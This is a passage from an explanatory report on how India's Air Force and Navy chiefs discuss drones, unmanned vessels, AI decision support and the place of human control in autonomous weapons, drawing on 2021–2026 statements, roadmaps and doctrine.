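The Air Force's history with drones supports his view. Rana (2026) reports in *How the Indian Air Force is preparing for drone warfare* that the Air Force acquired Israeli Harpy loitering munitions in the late 1990s. It formed its first drone squadron at Bhatinda in 2000, with Israeli Searchers for surveillance. It added the longer-range Heron in 2003 and the Harop loitering munition in 2009, under a $100 million deal.

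But these were small numbers of costly imported machines, and the case for a separate force depends on a different kind of drone. Ashutosh Dixit, who then held the tri-service post of Chief of Integrated Defence Staff, described it in May 2026 at a seminar held by the Air Force's think tank. ThePrint's *Drones no longer enablers, they’re replacing manned aircraft roles* (2026) reports him as saying that Russia launched more than 56,000 drone attacks on Ukraine in 2025. He argued that commanders once had to choose between accuracy and numbers unless they could spend heavily, and that drones had ended that trade-off. If he is right, a few squadrons of Herons are only limited preparation for future wars.

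Dixit did not ask for a separate drone force, but Ukraine made unmanned systems a separate branch of its military in 2024, and Russia followed in 2025. Such a branch can recruit people who would never qualify as pilots, and buy from small companies that change their designs every few weeks. It also has its own budget, whereas drones in the Indian Air Force may well lose out to fighters, because fighter pilots usually run air forces and India's is badly short of fighters. The case for independent air forces was similar. Britain created the first one in 1918 partly because it feared the army and navy would misuse aircraft.

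Singh's best argument is that fighters, missile batteries and drones share the same airspace and need common control, or they will shoot at each other. The Army's 380 infantry drone platoons already make that control harder. He is clearly right about unmanned wingmen, which have no purpose without a fighter to lead them. His argument is weaker for cheap attack drones, which need neither a pilot nor a runway. The test of his position will be how many of these attack drones the Air Force buys without anyone whose main job is to request them.

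### Humans in the loop

At the same seminar in May, Singh backed Dixit, saying that drones had gone from eyes in the sky to "claws in the sky". But he added that crewed aircraft and the "human in loop" would remain, citing the major militaries' investment in a sixth generation of fighters.

That investment is good evidence that air forces expect to keep pilots, but not that humans will stay in control of attacks, because a pilot can sit in one aircraft while software chooses targets for four others. A human "in the loop" normally approves each attack, while a human "on the loop" watches and can step in. Anil Chopra, a retired air marshal, was more careful about this difference in an interview with Rana (2026), *The future isn’t manned vs unmanned*. He expected people to stay "on-the-loop" in the most demanding kinds of combat, but not always in the loop.

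Dixit's view seems closer to Chopra's. He predicted that autonomous machines would dominate every battlefield and that people would "become commanders of autonomous operations". He also warned that without secure data links "this entire edifice collapses". Dependence on secure data links is also the weak point of CATS.

### Predictive AI and integration

Singh talked about AI mostly as a planning tool. In Kanpur on 22 August 2026, he said that the Air Force was using predictive AI to forecast likely events and building "digital twins", virtual models of real things or situations. A digital twin of an air base, for example, could help planners estimate how many hits on the runway would stop its fighters from taking off. Webindia123's *IAF turning to predictive AI and digital twins* (2026) reports that he also urged organisations to share data and learn from mistakes, no matter who made them.

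Shared data is a sensible priority, since a model of engine failures improves with each failure reported. Forecasting an enemy's actions is harder, because planners can learn from past data what Pakistan's air force usually does, but an enemy often tries to do something different. None of the Kanpur remarks concerned weapons. In October Singh also said that India needed an "AI-enabled force", according to the Punjabi-language newspaper Punjabi Jagran (2026), but again he did not say what the AI should be allowed to decide.

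He was more sceptical in an interview a few days before he left office. He told Sharma (2026), in *‘A Stealth Aircraft’s Arrival Is Not Capability’*, that technology alone does not create military advantage. He was talking partly about India's planned stealth fighter, but the point also applies to the Warrior. Even if HAL delivered a hundred Warriors, they would add little until the Tejas had a reliable link to them and its pilots had practised using it.

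### The September 2026 roadmap

In September 2026, Dixit, by then vice chief, released the Unmanned Aircraft Systems Roadmap, which sets out in a single document what the Air Force wants from drones. He released it at the service's first "Dronathon", a three-day event at the Pokhran firing range with more than 20 Indian companies and other developers. The Air Force also demonstrated Vayu UTtaM, an Indian system for tracking drones in crowded airspace. Singh's argument for keeping drones in the same structure as other weapons depends on such equipment.

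Rana describes the roadmap as a guide for Indian companies and laboratories to what the service wants. It covers engines, sensors, payloads, communication links, autonomy and electronic warfare as well as complete aircraft. These are the areas where India has depended most on imports. A start-up can learn from the roadmap that the Air Force may want its radio even if the service has no use for another small quadcopter, though the document places no orders.

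The Air Force and the other services wanted a surveillance drone that could fly at 30,000 feet and stay up for 24 hours. TAPAS, an earlier Indian drone developed by DRDO, reached about 28,000 feet and 18 hours, and in January 2024 the programme lost its priority status. Later that year India signed a deal for 31 American MQ-9B drones, eight of them for the Air Force, with deliveries due to begin in 2029. A roadmap helps only if the Air Force then buys Indian products that meet it, or accepts that an 18-hour drone now may be more useful than a 24-hour one in five years.

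Cost is the other reason for urgency. An attacker can send drones that cost a few lakh rupees each (a lakh is 100,000), and the defender may have to shoot them down with missiles that cost crores (tens of millions) and were bought to stop fighters and cruise missiles. HAL has chosen not to compete in cheap drones. Sunil said in April that many start-ups were already testing drones like Iran's Shahed and that HAL would concentrate on the Warrior.

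### The fighter shortage and China

The Air Force has 29 fighter squadrons, and reports put its official requirement at 42 or 42.5. Singh said in October that it needed 36 to 40 new fighters a year to close the gap. A shortfall of 13 squadrons, at 18 aircraft each, is 234 aircraft, so closing it at that rate would take about six years, or longer if more old fighters retire. HAL says it can build 24 of the latest Tejas, the Mk-1A, each year. It was supposed to deliver the first in March 2024, but the Air Force was still waiting in November, when Business Standard published *For the IAF, jointness has never been a new idea* (2026), an interview with Singh shortly after he retired.

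In that interview Singh listed unmanned systems among the "force multipliers" that make up for a lack of fighters, along with tankers, radar aircraft and electronic warfare. Surveillance drones and loitering munitions can do this by taking over some missions, which frees fighters for others. CATS can't make up for missing fighters in the same way, because each group of Warriors needs a Tejas to lead it. The delays to the Tejas therefore also delay CATS.

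Singh did not dispute that China has the larger air force, but said that "its operations against India are constrained by the geography of the Tibetan plateau". Many of China's airfields near India are above 3,500 metres, where aircraft must take off with less fuel or fewer weapons because the air is thin. Most Indian bases are much lower. This gives India an advantage, though it shrinks as China lengthens its runways and adds missiles and drones that do not need them. Singh had been less reassuring in January 2025, when he told a seminar that China was advancing quickly in technology as well as numbers.

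### Dixit's first weeks as chief

Dixit took over as the 29th chief at the start of November 2026. In his first statement, he said drones, AI and other new technologies were reshaping the nature of war, according to Hindustan Times' *Drones, AI and more* (2026). He said the Air Force had to adapt to the country's needs over the next decade while staying ready to fight now. He did not revive the question of a separate drone force in the statement, and he assumes in his roadmap that the Air Force will run its own drones.

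He was more specific at a security summit in New Delhi on 16 November, where he argued that self-reliance should be judged by combat readiness rather than industrial output. Deccan Chronicle's *Aatmanirbharta Foundation Of India's Future Combat Readiness* (2026) reports that he ruled out depending on foreign powers for source code, spares, munitions or engines in a future war. Seth made a similar case for the Army a few weeks later.

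The Tejas, which HAL chose as the mother ship for CATS, shows how far the Air Force is from that standard. By April 2026, General Electric, the American company that makes the fighter's engines, had delivered six of the 99 that HAL ordered in 2021. The radar, electronic warfare equipment and helmet displays come from Israel, where factories shut down under Iranian bombardment earlier that year and HAL had to bring its staff home. Sunil said that India had enough stocks for 2026.

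## The Navy: unmanned vessels and the human role in war at sea

The Navy has a stronger practical case for autonomy than the other two services, because the sea is too large for its ships to watch and radio barely works under water. It has had a roadmap for unmanned systems since 2021. So far it has mostly flown foreign-designed surveillance drones and tested Indian boats that steer themselves. Its chiefs have said much more about acquiring these systems than about what they should be allowed to attack.

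### Watching, searching and striking

A radar 30 metres up a ship's mast has a horizon of about 23 km, because the earth curves away beneath the beam. At 6,000 metres, a drone's radar has a horizon of about 320 km. The drone's radar will lose small boats among the waves at much shorter range, but it can still check a stretch of sea that would otherwise need a line of warships.

Mines are another reason. India retired its last minesweeper in 2019, and the Defence Acquisition Council cleared the purchase of 12 replacements only in July 2025. That November, DRDO announced small underwater vehicles that scan the seabed with sonar and cameras and use AI to pick out objects that look like mines. The vehicles do the slow, dangerous searching, and people can then decide what to destroy. Missing a mine is a more serious error than raising a false alarm, because a missed mine can sink a ship and a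 false alarm takes an hour to check.

Submarines are harder to find. In July 2021 Admiral Karambir Singh called underwater domain awareness, or knowing what is moving below the surface, one of the most critical areas for India, according to Navy Recognition's *Indian Navy to develop use of UUV Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (2021). Radio waves fade within metres in seawater, so a submerged vehicle has to communicate by sound, which travels at about 1,500 metres per second. A message takes ten seconds to travel 15 km and carries very little data. An operator cannot steer by camera over such a link, so the vehicle has to navigate alone. An armed one would have to choose its own target, carry out an attack that someone had approved earlier, or wait for permission that might arrive too late.

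Unmanned boats have also proved effective in attack. Ukraine has sunk Russian warships with explosive-laden boats, and the Houthi movement in Yemen has used uncrewed boats against merchant ships in the Red Sea. In *Charting the Future Fleet of Indian Naval Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)*, Prasad (2026) draws on both wars and on Operation Sindoor to argue that India must integrate such boats with its major warships. Prasad is a naval captain and does not speak for the chief. Ukraine's crews mostly steer their boats over satellite links and pick the targets themselves, as its soldiers do with small drones on land.

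For about a century, navies have used weapons that select their own targets. An influence mine explodes when the magnetism or noise of a passing hull matches its settings, and the sailors who laid it may be hundreds of kilometres away. An armed unmanned boat that searched for and attacked vessels matching a set description would be like a mine that moves. It would operate in waters where fishing boats and merchant ships far outnumber warships.

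### The SeaGuardian and the Matangi

In November 2020 the Navy leased two unarmed MQ-9B SeaGuardian drones from the American company General Atomics. A SeaGuardian can take off, follow a route and land by itself. Its radar finds ships, and software can compare them with the identity signals that merchant ships broadcast. A ship without a signal might be a smuggler, a warship or a fishing boat with a broken transmitter. The crew at a ground station decides which ships to examine with the camera, and commanders decide whether to send a warship. If the satellite link fails, the drone flies a route the crew set beforehand. That is reasonable for an unarmed aircraft, but the MQ-9B can also carry weapons.

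The Matangi, an uncrewed boat built by the Indian start-up Sagar Defence Engineering, set out from Mumbai in October 2024 on a planned voyage of about 1,500 km to Thoothukudi, near India's southern tip. People chose the destination, and the software was to steer and keep clear of other vessels. Keeping clear is difficult because the boat has to judge which vessel should give way, and a fisherman hauling in a net may not follow the rules. But the boat can avoid an obstacle without knowing whose it is, so such a voyage tests seamanship and provides little evidence that the boat could tell a naval patrol craft from a coastguard one.

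Indian Masterminds reports that Indian firms, including Sagar, have also tested armed boats designed to attack in coordinated swarms, and that the Navy has approved the purchase of 12 long-range autonomous surface vessels. It does not specify who would authorise the armed vessels to fire.

### The roadmap and the deliveries

Ashok Kumar, vice chief under Admiral Karambir Singh, disclosed in July 2021 that the Navy had approved an "unmanned road map", which the defence minister released that October. ThePrint's *India’s unmanned roadmap is not only for UAVs but also for systems* reports that in 2023 Singh's successor, Admiral R. Hari Kumar, stressed that the road map covered unmanned systems in general as well as aircraft, and that the defence ministry had approved it. He was in Goa to see off the Navy's last Il-38 patrol aircraft. Brahmand News' 2023 article of the same title adds that he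 said work was "in progress" to bring in unmanned aircraft.

Public accounts of the roadmap contain no quantities or dates. The firmest figures come from individual purchases:

| System | Stage reached |
|---|---|
| 2 SeaGuardians | Leased in November 2020; one ditched in the Bay of Bengal in September 2024 |
| 40 surveillance drones for warships | Request for information, June 2022 |
| Drishti-10, an Israeli-designed surveillance drone assembled in Hyderabad | First one received in January 2024; another crashed before delivery in January 2025 |
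| 15 MQ-9Bs, the Navy's share of 31 | Contract signed in October 2024, deliveries due from 2029 |
| 12 autonomous surface vessels | Purchase approved |

The 40 ship-based drones would change daily work at sea the most, because a frigate's crew could see beyond the horizon without waiting for an aircraft from shore. Kadidal (2022) reports that the Navy wanted them for warships more than 100 metres long, mainly to find targets, intercept signals and watch the sea around a group of ships, but also for anti-piracy work and rescue. The Navy described these drones in a request for information, which only asks companies what they could offer.

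The Navy has meanwhile continued to publish plans. Kalyan Ray's *Indian Navy releases vision document on naval aviation* describes one from February 2025 that includes several types of remotely piloted aircraft. The defence ministry released its 15-year technology roadmap later that year, and Naval News' *India Unveils 15-Year Technology and Capability Roadmap for Navy* calls its naval requirements "tentative". *Unmanned Maritime Systems*, by the retired rear admiral Nadkarni (2026), puts India somewhat behind the United States and China in developing and producing unmanned vessels, though the table suggests a wider gap.

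### Swavlamban

The Navy looks for Indian suppliers at Swavlamban ("self-reliance"), an annual seminar held since July 2022. Prime Minister Narendra Modi attended the first, when Hari Kumar was Navy chief, and launched a challenge to bring 75 Indian technologies into the Navy by August 2023. Each technology counted equally toward the target, whether it was a piece of software or an armed boat.

Admiral Krishna Swaminathan said in October 2026, on the eve of the fifth seminar, that attendance had grown from about 800 at the first to nearly 3,000 in 2025. webindia123's *Swavlamban 2026 to strengthen Indian Navys self-reliance* (2026) reports his view that laboratories, universities and start-ups are already creating the technologies of future battlefields. Attendance shows that companies are interested, but the number of prototypes that became fleet orders would be a better measure of the seminar's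 success. Swaminathan seems to share this concern, since he said a week later that innovations must become operational capabilities within a reasonable time.

Much of the Navy's AI work has little to do with weapons. In early 2022 it said it had about 30 AI projects, in areas including translation, managing supplies, predicting when machinery will fail and tracking ships.

### Tripathi and the 2025 doctrine

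Admiral Dinesh K. Tripathi released a new Indian Maritime Doctrine on 2 December 2025. The Statesman's *Navy unveils updated maritime doctrine, adds ‘no-war, no-peace’ to conflict spectrum* notes that the Navy had last revised the doctrine in 2009, apart from minor amendments in 2015. In a statement quoted in NewsDrum's *Navy chief unveils new Indian maritime doctrine*, the Navy said the new edition emphasised "the integration of uncrewed systems, autonomous platforms, and emerging technologies".

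In *Indian Maritime Doctrine 2025*, an assessment for IDSA, Singh and Vignesh (2026) report that the doctrine discusses possible uses of unmanned and autonomous systems across the whole range of naval operations. They say it also sets out a future role for AI in processing large amounts of live data, making predictions, detecting threats and providing "autonomous decision-support tools". Such a tool might rank the aircraft and ships around a frigate by how dangerous they look, and leave the captain to decide.

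A ship's captain may have very little time to respond to a missile. One skimming the waves at 300 metres per second, just under the speed of sound, covers the last 25 km in about 80 seconds, and a supersonic one takes less than 30. In that time an officer has little chance to question the software's ranking, the same problem that Dwivedi's fast kill chains raise for the Army. Because the time is so short, many warships already have close-in guns that can fire automatically.

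Putting a person in charge does not guarantee a better decision. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's system had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. Good decision support might have prevented the attack, which supports the doctrine's approach as long as the crew has time to use that support.

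The doctrine also adds a category called "No War, No Peace", for long periods of tension and occasional skirmishes. Singh and Vignesh connect it with attacks on undersea cables and with the Red Sea crisis. Unmanned vessels suit such periods because losing one kills nobody, but an opponent may be quicker to seize or sink one for the same reason. In 2016 a Chinese naval ship picked up an American underwater drone off the Philippines and kept it for several days. India would need to decide in advance how a boat like the Matangi should respond when strangers try to board it, particularly if it is armed.

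Aviation Defence Universe's *Navy day press conference* reports that Tripathi called personnel central to the Navy's strategic objectives and promised a new maritime strategy early the next year. He released the strategy at a commanders' conference in April 2026, according to Lokmat Times' *Naval Commanders' Conference 2026 concludes* (2026). The Navy was also considering how to defend against drones. In an interview with IADB, a defence magazine, it said that uncrewed systems, "especially the autonomous variants", were reshaping the battlespace at sea, and pointed to their frequent use in the Red Sea.

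### Swaminathan on people and self-reliance

Swaminathan made his best-known remark on the human role on 5 September 2026, when he told graduating cadets at an Army officers' academy in Chennai that the character of warfare may have changed but that war "still remains a profoundly human endeavour" (The Pioneer, *Human element remains decisive in modern war*, 2026). He said the men and women who fight and lead would continue to determine the outcome, whatever the weapons.

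He was talking about courage and leadership to people about to command soldiers, and the newspaper's account does not mention AI or drones. Like Dwivedi's phrase "human-centric technology", the remark is not a promise of human control.

He was more concrete about supply. At the Delhi Defence Dialogue on 3 November he called self-reliance a "strategic necessity", citing the war in Ukraine's disruption of supply chains. The New Indian Express' *Need a Navy that can fight, sustain and adapt without external dependencies* (2026) reports that he wanted India to work with friendly countries from a position of strength, not to isolate itself. Seth's "technological SWARAJ" for the Army followed a month later. The Navy is closer to self-reliance in ships than in drones. On Navy Day, 4 December, Swaminathan said that all the warships under construction had been designed in India and were being built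 there, according to Prokerala's *Maritime security essential for nation's prosperity*. The SeaGuardian drone is American and the Drishti-10 drone is an Israeli design.

On 16 November he told another security conference that the Navy now treated cyber, space and the "cognitive domain" (roughly, what people believe and decide) as theatres of war. The headline of Open Magazine's *Indian Navy's future war plan* (2026) adds AI to the list, but the article does not include AI among the domains it attributes to him. Swaminathan also said that surveillance satellites had made the battlespace "virtually transparent". If so, large warships will be harder to hide, which is a good argument for spreading sensors and weapons among many small uncrewed vessels. Submarines remain the main exception to this transparency.

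The Navy's vice chief, Vice Admiral Ajay Kochhar, made its most direct recent statement on AI on 19 October. Daily Pioneer's *Navy eyes multi-domain capabilities, from AI to quantum technology* (2026) reports that the Navy is trying to strengthen itself in every domain, from air and underwater to AI and quantum technology. This makes AI a domain of its own, whereas the doctrine treats it as a means of fighting in the other domains. The doctrine's approach is more useful because an officer can ask what a particular tool decides and who checks it.

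Swaminathan returned to uncrewed systems at his Navy Day press conference on 2 December. He said the Navy was speeding up their introduction "to augment conventional platforms", and named a vision document and the Integrated Uncrewed Systems Roadmap as the framework, according to Prokerala's *20 warships deployed in Western Arabian Sea to safeguard India's interests* (2026). "Augment" means that drones will support the crewed fleet rather than replace part of it. His numbers were all for conventional forces. The Hitavada's *Navy planning to have 230-ship maritime force with 500 aircraft* (2026) reports a planned fleet of 230 ships, up from the present 130 to 150 warships and submarines. Neither report gives a comparable figure for uncrewed vessels.

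### China's navy

At the same press conference, Swaminathan said "China has not posed a naval threat to India so far", but promised a response if it acted against Indian interests. Open Magazine's *China Hasn't Posed Naval Threat to India Yet* (2026) reports that he said Chinese ships had been in the Indian Ocean since 2008, when piracy was common there. Hari Kumar said in December 2022 that four to six Chinese warships were usually in the region, along with research vessels and many fishing boats.

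The chiefs' reported remarks about China mostly concern ships and rarely mention unmanned systems. In late 2019, China released about a dozen underwater gliders in the Indian Ocean. These small drones drift and sink for months while measuring the water. Temperature and salt content determine how sound travels, so oceanographic measurements can also help a navy find submarines or hide its own. A patrol aircraft is unlikely to notice a two-metre glider below the surface, so India would need the underwater sensors and vehicles that Karambir Singh's priority implied. That part of the Navy's unmanned plans has produced the fewest visible results so far.
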